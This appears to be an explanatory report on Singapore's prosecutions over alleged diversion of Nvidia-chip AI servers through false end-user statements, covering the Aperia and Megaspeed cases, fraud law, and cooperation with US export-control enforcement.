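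Balakrishnan defended the policy by arguing that Singapore could not reasonably police all the export controls that about 200 countries could each invent. He also argued that a small state depends on common rules and needs to say the same thing in Beijing and Washington.

The practical argument is less convincing than the argument from neutrality. Very few countries design chips that others urgently want to restrict, and Singapore could adopt one rule on AI servers without adopting 199 others. On neutrality, China also has export controls, and if Singapore enforced American rules simply because the United States had made them, it would struggle to explain why it ignored Chinese ones.

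Although Singapore is neutral, it has good reasons to keep the United States content. Its companies and government need advanced chips that only foreign firms can supply. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to such chips. Singapore was placed in the second tier with about 150 others, below the 18 closest partners, and faced a national cap. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, but it had shown how quickly Washington could limit Singapore's supply. Singapore Customs helps American investigators where Singapore's law allows, and ministers say this is in the national interest.

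### When a lie about the end user becomes fraud

Singapore can also act against diversion through its ordinary criminal law. Section 424B of the Penal Code covers fraud by false representation or non-disclosure in connection with contracts for goods or services. Broadly, a person commits the offence by dishonestly or fraudulently telling the other party something he or she knows is untrue or misleading.

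The reseller's end-user statement fits this description. The reseller told the maker it would use the server in its own data centre when it had already promised the machine to someone else. It lied because the maker might otherwise have questioned or refused the order. The lie concerned a contract for goods, and the reseller told it in Singapore. It makes no difference that the reseller later filled in its export permit correctly.

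The maker gave up goods that it might have refused to sell had it known the facts, and it may now face an American investigation. A defence lawyer might still argue that the maker lost nothing because it received the full price, but Singapore's law on fraud also looks at the advantage that a deceiver hopes to gain. A scarce server that the reseller could not have obtained honestly is an advantage, even at full price.

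The Singapore offence is lying to the maker about the end user. Prosecutors have to show that the buyer's statement was false and that the buyer knew this at the time. They do not have to prove that anyone broke American law, though US controls explain why the maker asked about the end user and why the buyer had a reason to lie. Nor do they necessarily have to trace the server to its final user, which helps greatly if investigators lose track of it in Malaysia.

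Singapore's police have relied on this idea. According to TrendForce's summary, Shanmugam said in March 2025 that suspects had allegedly misled suppliers about the end users before the servers went to Malaysia. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports charges of fraud by false representation, as well as money-laundering charges against people who allegedly handled the proceeds. Later buyers may also commit a money-laundering offence if they acquire servers with good reason to believe that someone else obtained them by fraud.

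This approach lets Singapore keep its trade honest without taking sides over the American controls. In principle, a buyer who lied to a Chinese supplier to get around a Chinese export rule could face the same fraud charge. But in practice, Singapore's fraud law currently supports the American controls, although it does not enforce them, because the United States has the strictest rules on AI chips and its suppliers ask the most questions about end users.

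### Where fraud law falls short

A fraud charge requires deception. If the reseller had told the maker that the server was going to Malaysia, and the Malaysian customer had then sent it to China, the reseller would have deceived nobody. The customer might have broken American law and perhaps Malaysian law, but Singapore would have had no obvious offence to prosecute.

Prosecutors face a similar problem when a buyer changes its plans. A company might buy servers for its own data centre, run short of money six months later and sell them to a Chinese buyer. Its statement would have been true when it made it. The resale could breach American controls and any promise in the contract not to resell, but prosecutors would find it hard to prove fraud unless they could show that the company had planned the sale from the start.

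The case is also weaker if the seller was not deceived. A sales manager who suspects the truth but wants the commission may help a buyer fill in the form convincingly. The buyer could then argue that the maker knew where the servers were going. Prosecutors might answer that the employee had deceived the company too, but their case would be harder to prove.

Fraud law also works slowly. Police usually learn of a false statement after the servers have gone, and a successful prosecution does not bring them back. A permit system gives officials a chance to stop a shipment at the border. Malaysia now requires permits for AI chips under a catch-all clause that, like Singapore's, grew out of efforts to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) describes the aim as restricting chips that may be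 used in activities related to such weapons. That aim fits most AI servers poorly, so Singapore might prefer to amend its law to cover AI chips explicitly.

Singapore could require a permit under its own law for every advanced AI server that leaves the country, wherever the server is going and whether its chips are American, Chinese or from elsewhere. The requirement would slow a trade that depends on speed, and officials would still have to judge whether the named user was genuine. They could at least compare the export application with the statement the buyer gave the supplier before the server left.

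## What do the Nvidia server prosecutions allege?

Prosecutors in Singapore accuse a group of traders of lying to three server makers about who would use the servers the traders were buying. They have charged five people and six companies, some with telling the lies and others with acquiring servers obtained through them. Investigators think the servers may have contained Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. But the police have not alleged that any chip reached China, and no court appears to have given a verdict on any of the charges.

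### The tip-off and the first charges

The case began with an anonymous tip-off. On 26 February 2025, officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three of them with fraud the next day. Two of the three, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, are Singaporeans who were executives at Aperia, a group of technology companies. The third, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

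Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, told reporters on 3 March that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which then sent them to Malaysia (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs*, 2025). He did not know whether the servers had stayed there. Officials assessed only that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips". Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for information because its own investigators could not establish what had happened outside the country.

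Shanmugam described the alleged deception differently from the charge sheets. Police wrote in the charge sheets that the defendants had falsely promised not to transfer the servers to anyone except the authorised end users, according to techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*. When a reporter asked who had received the false statements, Shanmugam mentioned customs-related documents and said that if those were inaccurate, the people who filed them had defrauded Singapore's own agencies. He was probably describing a second line of inquiry. None of the charges known since then concerns a false customs declaration, and the alleged victims are all suppliers.

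On 6 March prosecutors brought a second charge each against Wei and Woon, so their cases covered both Dell and Supermicro. They also amended Li's charge to include an alleged offence in 2023. Digital Watch's *Singapore expands charges in server fraud case* reports that the police had seized 42 electronic devices by then and were working with foreign agencies to trace the money. The court set bail at S$1 million for Li, S$800,000 for Wei and S$600,000 for Woon.

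### Sixteen months of investigation

Little happened in public for the next year. On 2 May 2025, the prosecution asked for a 12-week adjournment because the police were still investigating, according to The Star's *Man allegedly linked to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* (2025). Li's lawyer wanted a pre-trial conference, where the court and both sides prepare for trial.

The two sides had much the same argument at the next hearing, on 27 June, when the deputy public prosecutor, Phoebe Tan, asked for another eight weeks. Malay Mail reported that the police had held ten interviews since May and examined 35 of 53 devices, and were waiting for replies from agencies in Singapore and abroad. Tan argued that the missing evidence could change the charges. Li's lawyer, Andrew Chua, questioned the delay but eventually withdrew his objection.

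Malay Mail, citing the broadcaster CNA, also reported an estimated value of US$390 million for the case. Nobody has published the calculation behind this figure or the number of servers it covers. At an illustrative US$300,000 each, it would buy 1,300 eight-chip servers. The police gave no total when they announced wider charges a year later, so the figure is best treated as an early estimate.

The fourth defendant appeared in court more than 13 months after the first three. On 2 April 2026, prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to defraud Dell. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), 22 people and companies are under investigation.

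Phoebe Tan's prediction that the charges might change proved correct. In July 2026 prosecutors added a third supplier, Asus, brought money-laundering charges against the Aperia executives, and charged companies for the first time. They charged the fifth individual, Shi Bingzhe, on 13 November, along with two more companies. (Claudia Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, dates his charges to 12 November, but the police date is the 13th.)

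### The alleged Aperia scheme

Wei was chief executive of Aperia International, Woon was head of sales and Lim ran its finances. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three conspired to mislead Dell, Supermicro and Asus. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026), they falsely told the suppliers that one of the Aperia companies would be the end user of the servers.

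Three companies in the group also face fraud charges: Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II). The police say the companies are responsible too because Wei, Woon and Lim made the statements as key officers. The companies face eight counts in total, and each executive also faces eight. This suggests each count concerns a statement about one company, although the police have not published the details of every count.

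The police have not said who the real end users were, or whether or how the suppliers checked Aperia's answers. The Edge Singapore reported in July 2026 that prosecutors had not accused Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro or Asus of wrongdoing. The fraud charges allege that the three server makers were deceived.

### The alleged Luxuriate Your Life scheme

Li's case is separate. The police do not allege that he conspired with the Aperia executives, although both cases involve false statements to Supermicro and both begin in November 2023.

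Li allegedly misled Supermicro twice that month by claiming that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers it wanted to buy and lease them to other companies. Early press reports simplified this into a claim that his company would be the end user. But according to the police, Supermicro already expected other companies to use the servers. Prosecutors therefore have to show that Luxuriate Your Life did not intend to keep and lease them, not just that other companies used them.

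He also allegedly told Supermicro that he was an employee of the company, while the police describe him as its controller, the person who really ran it. The difference could matter to a supplier checking who was behind an order.

Luxuriate Your Life faces two fraud charges of its own. Li faces three further charges that concern how he ran his business and handled its money:

- taking part knowingly in running Luxuriate Your Life for a fraudulent purpose
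- helping someone gain unauthorised access to another company's bank account
- helping the director of another company to neglect his duties

The bank charge has been part of the case since its first weeks. Singapore Law Watch's *up to 1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* reports the allegation that Li used a corporate account at OCBC, a Singapore bank, in June 2024 to make and receive transfers for Luxuriate Your Life. In July 2026, the police instead alleged that another person accessed the account and that Li abetted this.

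### The 917 servers

The charges against Shi concern servers that Aperia had already obtained. The Singapore Police Force announced the charges in *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026), the police allege that two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Shi was a director of Superphi and the chief operating officer of NJ Global.

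The police allege that the two companies acquired the servers despite having reasonable grounds to believe they were the proceeds of Aperia International's fraud, and that Shi, as a key officer, consented to the purchases. This offence is a form of money laundering. Press reports describe it in different ways. AsiaOne's report opens by saying that he consented to fraud by false representation, which would mean that he had agreed to the lies told to suppliers.

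For each transaction, prosecutors filed one charge against a company and one against Shi. Superphi faces six charges, NJ Global 35 and Shi 41. The average purchase was about 22 servers. *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) values the purchases at more than US$100 million, or at least US$109,000 per server. An ordinary business server costs far less, which fits the suspicion that these were AI servers, but the price does not identify the chips inside.

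These sales could also be important evidence against the Aperia executives. If Aperia International was selling servers to two other companies from May 2024, prosecutors can ask why its officers were still telling suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user.

But the sales alone do not show who used the 917 servers. A finance company can buy equipment and lease it back to the seller, who keeps running it in the same building. Nobody has publicly suggested that this happened here, but the police have not said where the servers were before or after the sales.

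### The charges and the money

The table lists the charges known by early December 2026. "Fraud" means fraud by false representation, and the penalties are the maximum for each count.

| Defendant | Position at the time, according to police | Charges | Maximum penalty per charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia International | 8 fraud, 3 money laundering | Fraud: 20 years in prison, a fine or both. Money laundering: 10 years, a S$500,000 fine or both |
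| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia International | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering | As for Wei |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia International | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering | As for Wei |
| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 fraud | 20 years, a fine or both |
| | | 1 fraudulent trading | 7 years, a S$15,000 fine or both |
| | | 1 abetting unauthorised computer access | 2 years, a S$5,000 fine or both |
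| | | 1 abetting a director's lack of diligence | 12 months or a S$5,000 fine |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director, Superphi; chief operating officer, NJ Global Financial | 41 money laundering | 10 years, a S$500,000 fine or both |
| Aperia International | | 5 fraud | A fine |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | | 2 fraud | A fine |
| A-Speed Infotech | | 1 fraud | A fine |
| Luxuriate Your Life | | 2 fraud | A fine |
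| Superphi | | 6 money laundering | A fine of S$1 million or twice the benefits, whichever is greater |
| NJ Global Financial | | 35 money laundering | As for Superphi |

The maximum penalties are a poor guide to likely sentences, so multiplying ten years by Shi's 41 charges would not give a useful estimate. The fines for Superphi and NJ Global could still be large. By Boult's valuation, the average transaction was worth at least US$2.4 million, or about S$3.1 million. If a court counted the full price as the benefit, the maximum fine for an average charge would be more than S$6 million.

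The money-laundering charges against the Aperia executives concern what they allegedly did with the profits. In each case, the police say that only part of the money came from crime.

| Person | What they acquired | Total value | Alleged proceeds of crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | A house | About S$55 million | About S$38 million |
| Wei | Money in personal bank accounts | About S$5.8 million | About S$3.2 million |
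| Woon | Money in personal bank accounts | About S$1.2 million | About S$1 million |
| Lim | Money in personal bank accounts | About S$1.2 million | About S$1 million |

Wei allegedly bought the house between July and October 2024. It is a "Good Class Bungalow" in Chee Hoon Avenue, Singapore's planning category for its most exclusive detached houses (Alkhatib 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The police have ordered that no one sell or otherwise dispose of it, and have seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. The S$56 million in seized assets reported in headlines includes both this money and the value of the house, which makes up nearly all of the total but has only been frozen.

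### What prosecutors must prove

Singapore treats a dishonest end-user statement as a fraud on the supplier, so the case against the Aperia executives depends on what they told suppliers and what they knew at the time. The prosecution must also connect each executive to the plan. A finance chief might approve payments without reading an end-user form, and a head of sales might not know what the chief executive had promised a customer. Messages between the three would therefore be valuable evidence, which may explain why investigators spent so long examining the seized devices.

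The July 2026 charges also changed the legal basis of the alleged conspiracy. Prosecutors first relied on Section 120B of the Penal Code, under which people broadly commit an offence as soon as they agree to commit a crime. The newer charges use Section 109, which covers helping to bring about an offence and requires that someone also acted on the agreement. This is harder to prove in principle, but should make little practical difference if the prosecution has the statements that the suppliers received.

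The case against Shi largely depends on the one against Aperia International, because the servers count as proceeds of crime only if Aperia obtained them by fraud. If a court finds that Aperia did not deceive its suppliers, the charges against Shi, Superphi and NJ Global should fail too. If it finds that Aperia did, prosecutors must still show that the two buyers had reasonable grounds to believe so and that Shi consented to the purchases. Reasonable grounds to believe are easier to prove than actual knowledge, but the police have not said what those grounds were. An unusual price or an odd set of documents might qualify, but buying a lot of servers from a reseller should not be enough on its own.

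To prove fraud, prosecutors may only need to show that Aperia had already arranged to pass a batch of servers to another company when it claimed to be buying for itself. They do not have to prove that any server reached China, or even that the servers contained Nvidia chips, since a lie about who will use an ordinary server can also be fraud.

This makes the case easier to win, but a conviction would show only that someone had lied to a server maker in Singapore. It would leave open whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips, which is the main question outside Singapore.

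### The defence so far

Wei has pleaded not guilty, according to *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026). In a statement on 6 July 2026, his lawyers at WongPartnership said he and the three Aperia companies would contest every charge. They described the deals as commercial transactions, subject to the rules of several countries, with suppliers and customers in the United States and elsewhere. They also said their clients were cooperating with the authorities so that "regulatory flux" would be taken into account.

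That phrase hints at an argument about changing export rules. The American limits did change in these years, and a trader could honestly have misunderstood them. Such confusion would be a good defence against a charge of breaking the rules, but a weaker one against a charge of lying about who would use a server. It might help if the rules were the reason Aperia's plans changed after it placed an order.

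The other defendants have said much less in public. In March 2025, lawyers for the first three either declined to comment or called the case complex because of its international scope. Li's lawyers have challenged the pace of the case, and one reserved the right to raise bail again, but neither appears to have set out a defence to the fraud charges. Reports of Shi's first hearing include no public statement from him or his lawyers.

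No trial appears to have started. The court scheduled pre-trial conferences for Wei and the Aperia companies on 14 August 2026, but the outcome of those conferences does not seem to be public. The cases against the first four defendants were still pending when Shi appeared in court in November. He and his two companies are due back on 4 January 2027, almost two years after the raids.

### Where did the servers go?

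Malaysia is the only destination Singapore's government has confirmed. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that there was some basis to assume the servers had gone on from Malaysia to somewhere else, but he declined to speculate. Investigators were still trying to find out where the servers had ended up in the following weeks, The Edge Singapore reported. The police gave no final destination when they widened the charges in July 2026.

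Hess's report describes an allegation that Wei and others rerouted the servers to China, but that allegation is not in the charges or the police statement about them. Smuggling to China is still a reasonable suspicion, given how much Chinese companies wanted these chips and how few they could buy openly.

The most specific claim of a Chinese connection concerns Li. On 22 November 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that he had helped to build a network supplying computing capacity to Chinese customers. This would not necessarily mean that chips went to China, because customers there can rent computing power over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. The claim also goes well beyond the charges against Li, which are about what he told Supermicro in November 2023 and how he ran his business.

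### The DeepSeek question

Many people assumed that the case was connected to DeepSeek because of its timing. American officials were already investigating how DeepSeek had obtained its chips, and AsiaOne reports that American lawmakers singled out Singapore in a January 2025 letter urging strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China. Singapore's police carried out their raids a few weeks later.

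Shanmugam said the case was unrelated to the speculation about American export controls, and that neither the United States nor any other government had provided the tip-off or asked for the investigation. But he was describing how the case began, and he did not rule out that DeepSeek had received some of the servers. When a reporter asked whether any chips had gone to China, and to DeepSeek in particular, he said he would be happy to share such information at an appropriate time if the government had it.

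Singapore has published nothing since then that links the defendants to DeepSeek. Superphi and NJ Global allegedly kept buying servers until February 2025, the month after DeepSeek released its assistant, so the last of the 917 servers cannot have helped to build it. Earlier purchases could have, but nobody has produced public evidence that they did.

A trial might not answer the question either. Customs and data-centre records in Malaysia would be more useful, as would server makers' serial number records, if investigators could match them to machines still in use.

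## What did the Megaspeed case show about cooperation between Singapore and the United States?

Singapore and the United States both investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, but Singapore did not know about the American inquiry for the first four months of its own. Officials from both countries visited the company together in June 2025. Singapore says it then repeatedly asked the United States for help with an important supplier, Supermicro, and received little. The United States put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026. Neither country appears to have charged the company, and neither has said publicly where Megaspeed's servers went.

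### What is Megaspeed?

Megaspeed describes itself as a core Nvidia partner in the Asia-Pacific region for cloud computing, which lets customers rent servers over the internet instead of owning them. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. At an illustrative US$300,000 per eight-chip server, US$4.6 billion would buy about 15,000 servers with more than 120,000 chips. The sum is also nearly 12 times the early estimate for the Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life cases, which came out of the same wider police investigation.

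Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. It changed its name in March 2023, when Huang Le Limited took it over. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident also known as Huang Le, was a director until that November, when a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, became the sole owner. Tan Yong Pong, whose whereabouts are unclear, is now the sole director of both companies. When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm. A supplier selling billions of dollars of equipment to a cloud company would have had good reason to ask questions, even though such a company needs little office space because its servers are in data centres elsewhere.

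American investigators want to know whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China. Evidence that it had Chinese customers would not prove this, because those customers could have rented its servers in Malaysia over the internet. Renting was much less restricted until 19 November 2026, when new American limits on large-scale renting to Chinese companies took effect.

In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls on Nvidia chips. Singapore police said they were also investigating whether the company had broken local law. Megaspeed has said that it complies with the law.

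### Two accounts of the investigation

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs published its account on 12 November 2026 in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The US Commerce and Justice departments responded to press reports about their own inquiry in a joint statement dated 17 November (Department of Justice, 2026). A blank cell in the table means that the government omitted the event from its statement.

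| Date | Singapore's account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
| February 2025 | Police and customs open their own investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed | |
| May 2025 | | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | On the 24th, BIS makes a voluntary check at Megaspeed, and Singapore learns of the American interest. Police interview Alice Huang and impound her passport | BIS agents and Singaporean officers make an on-site check and interview Alice Huang. Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
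| After June 2025 | | Justice takes the lead in the criminal investigation (no date given) |
| 7 July 2025 | Police and prosecutors ask US officials to help secure Supermicro's cooperation | |
| From September 2025 | Police repeat the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI | |
| February 2026 | Police find insufficient evidence against Alice Huang over the server declarations. They warn her for giving them inaccurate information and bar her from re-entering | |

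The two versions barely conflict, but they leave out different things. The Americans do not mention Singapore's requests for help and date no events between June 2025 and November 2026.

The two governments first missed an opportunity to share information in the first half of 2025. By 3 March, Singapore had publicly said that it was asking the United States for information about AI servers. The US Commerce Department had by then been investigating Megaspeed for at least two months, but Singapore says it learned of this only in June. Investigators often have good reason to keep a case secret, because a leak could prompt a suspect to move the goods. But if the two sides had compared names in March, Singapore would have known which company most worried US officials, and the Americans would have known that police were already checking its declarations.

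The June visit went better. BIS agents have no power to enter a company's premises in Singapore, so they needed consent. Singapore's police also had powers that BIS lacked, such as impounding a passport. The Justice Department calls the visit an "enforcement action", while Singapore stresses that it was voluntary. Neither government has published what the agents found.

### Why did Singapore let Alice Huang leave?

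Police kept Alice Huang's passport for eight months. They were investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, not espionage, and in February 2026 they concluded that they could not establish an offence. They returned the passport on the 26th and she left the same day.

Police also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, she had been chief executive, chairperson and one of the people who controlled the company, although her formal directorship had ended in 2023. She received a stern warning, which police can give instead of prosecuting and which is not a conviction. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later defended the outcome, saying there was no basis for further prosecution. His explanation is a good one for the server declarations but less complete for her answers to police, since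 lying to them can itself be an offence, though the ministry says it has treated similar cases the same way.

The decision did not clear Megaspeed. Police are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since February 2025. Their absence seriously hampers the investigation. In the Aperia case, police could arrest executives who were in Singapore and examine their phones and computers.

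### The dispute over Supermicro

Singapore's main complaint is that Supermicro, the American server maker and an alleged victim in the Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life cases, gave police what the ministry calls "limited cooperation". The ministry also says that American authorities provided limited information or help despite repeated requests. A server maker's records could be valuable because they may show who ordered a server, who the buyer said would use it, and its serial number.

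*Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang's friend* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Supermicro rejected the charge of limited cooperation and told Fortune that Megaspeed was "never" its customer. The claim about Megaspeed does not contradict Singapore's account, because the ministry did not say that Megaspeed had bought directly from Supermicro. The police were investigating several companies, and Megaspeed could have obtained Supermicro servers through one of the others. In that case, Supermicro's records would list the reseller, and police would need serial numbers to trace the servers further.

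American officials have not publicly explained how they handled the requests. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that, when asked about cooperation, the State Department had nothing to add and the FBI did not reply. The Justice Department pointed to its March announcement that it had arrested Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two others. The three allegedly routed about US$2.5 billion of servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. Supermicro has not been charged.

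The Liaw case may explain some of the silence. Prosecutors are often reluctant to give another country evidence they plan to use in court, and a company under scrutiny at home has reason to be careful about what it tells foreign police. But Singapore first asked for help eight months before the arrests in that case, and an ongoing case need not prevent officials from sharing basic sales records.

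Singapore's complaint is credible because it gives dates and names the agencies, and American officials did not deny it when asked. It is harder to know how much the missing information mattered. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) links the finding of insufficient evidence to the limited help, but the ministry describes both in the same statement without saying that one caused the other. Police might have failed to build a case against Alice Huang even with every Supermicro invoice, because they would still have had to show what she knew about each declaration.

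A more troubling possible explanation is that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025, as press reports alleged. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, a summary for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, treats the joint statement as a rebuttal, but it is a weak one because the American chronology stops just before the alleged pause and does not date the handover to the Justice Department. Even if Commerce paused its inquiry, that would not explain the lack of help from the Justice Department and the FBI, which began receiving Singapore's requests in September.

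### American criticism

Some of the sharpest American criticism was of the US government. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, demanded to know why the Commerce Department had taken so long to blacklist Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar complaint and asked whether Nvidia had known its client and made a robust effort to prevent leakage. Democratic lawmakers opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence over the Commerce investigation, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

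Nvidia replied that it had recently formed a committee to oversee export compliance and national security risks. It had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before the government blacklisted the company but a month after Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records. The early listing therefore doesn't show that Nvidia spotted the problem first.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) criticised Singapore in a regulation it announced on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement took effect three days after the announcement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU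 Remote Access* (2026). The rule exempts chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sales. An exporter can therefore still supply an American cloud company's data centre in Singapore without a licence, but needs one to supply a local competitor.

In the rule, BIS also warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. This creates a new risk for Singapore, whose stated policy is not to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, although the warning does not single it out. The rule adopts much of the strict licensing that American lawmakers had urged in January 2025.

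In Singapore's reply on 17 November, Wong said that the government would act against businesses that used the country to get around foreign controls, and that it could facilitate American checks on chip users there. He repeated that Singapore would not enforce the controls itself. Tham (2026), in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that Wong was more concerned about chips that companies use locally than about those only billed to Singapore. The offer of checks does not fully address the American concern. By the ministry's own account, servers passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and a check on data centres in Singapore would not find them.

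### What did the Entity List rule find?

On 23 November BIS filed the rule that put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, citing the "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved in the diversion of advanced computing commodities" to unauthorised uses or users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that this wording does not mean any diversion happened. The phrase "or becoming" covers a company that has done nothing wrong yet but might.

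The rule also contains a harsher-sounding phrase, which Liang quotes, about companies "acting contrary to the national security or foreign policy interests of the United States". This is a broad legal ground for listing a company and does not identify a shipment, a chip or a Chinese recipient.

| Company | Reported connection |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed International (Singapore) | The main company |
| Swiftdata (Singapore) | Its parent |
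| Speedmatrix (Malaysia) | Subsidiary |
| MSFusion (Malaysia) | Subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International (Malaysia, according to the rule) | Subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Subsidiary |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Alibaba subsidiary that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix |

The list of companies is also puzzling, because "PT" is the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian limited company, and Malaysia's trade ministry says only two of the seven are listed under Malaysia.

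The licence requirement covers everything subject to American export rules, and BIS will presume that it should refuse applications. The companies may have trouble getting spare parts. But the listing does not take away hardware they already have, and it may have little effect on direct sales of new Nvidia chips because Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed.

The delay also makes it harder to treat the listing as a judgement about the evidence. Commerce had added no companies to the list since October 2025. Reuters reported that the department had held off listing more than 100 others flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, while the administration tried to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. Officials could have had strong evidence against Megaspeed for months and waited for political reasons, or acted when they did because of the scandal over Jensen Huang.

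Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and complies with American controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has hired a US law firm to count its graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia designs, and to check its compliance. A complete count, matched to serial numbers and locations, would be better evidence than anything either government has published, though outsiders would need to see the results and know who had checked them. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will use every legal means to protect its rights.

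### No government sees the whole chain

The case was difficult partly because the evidence was spread across several countries. The Ministry of Home Affairs says police were checking whether servers had gone on from Malaysia to another destination, contrary to what companies had declared in Singapore. Police could not rely on those declarations, so they needed records from the country the servers came from and the places where the servers ended up.

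| Who | What they can usually see | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and server makers | Orders, serial numbers, buyers' statements about end users | What happens to a server after delivery |
| United States | American suppliers' records and its own intelligence | Premises and company files abroad, unless the host country helps |
| Singapore | Local company, bank and customs records; suspects who are in the country | Suppliers' files in the United States; data centres in Malaysia |
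| Malaysia | Import and export declarations; data centres on its territory | What the buyer told the supplier |
| China | Servers that arrive there | It may see enough, but has little reason to help enforce controls aimed at it |

A false end-user statement is easy to miss because the supplier's file in the United States and the customs file in Singapore can each look normal until someone compares them. Finding out what happened next also requires Malaysian records.

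The two governments also want the information for different purposes. An American official may care most about where a server is now, while a Singapore prosecutor may care more about what the buyer intended when placing the order. To cooperate, each side therefore has to spend time on evidence that may be more useful to the other.

### The planned mechanism

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, discussed Megaspeed with the US deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, during a visit to Washington on 12 and 13 November. On 16 November she said the two countries had agreed to keep communicating about the investigations involving Megaspeed and Supermicro (AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026)). On 17 November she and Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, agreed to follow up on practical arrangements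 for Singapore's continued access to American technology.

On 24 November, hours after the Entity List filing, the prime minister said in Canberra that Singapore was working with Washington to share information and create "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". He called this complex because Singapore does not have full information on where the chips end up. Asked whether the United States had helped enough, he replied that Singapore had requested some information and "not all of it was forthcoming". The journalist Wong Pei Ting (2026) reports this exchange in *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

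The plan would let Singapore help without giving up its neutrality. American officials would enforce American rules, and Singapore would supply information or arrange access. But if Singapore regularly gave BIS customs records so that BIS could punish Singapore companies, China might see little difference between that and Singapore enforcing the controls itself.

Neither government appears to have published the details or a starting date by early December. How useful the arrangement is will depend much on whether the two governments share information routinely or only on request. Sharing only on request would have done little in the first four months of the Megaspeed inquiry, when Singapore did not know there was anything to ask about. A better system would automatically compare buyers' statements to American suppliers with Singapore's export records. The new American licence requirement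 should help, because exporters will have to tell BIS about many end users before the servers leave.

It also matters whether information flows both ways. The prime minister described a mechanism for American enforcement, but Singapore's unmet requests were for evidence to use in its own cases. If the final arrangement gives BIS faster access to Singapore while Singapore's police still have to wait for supplier records, it will repeat the imbalance the ministry complained about.

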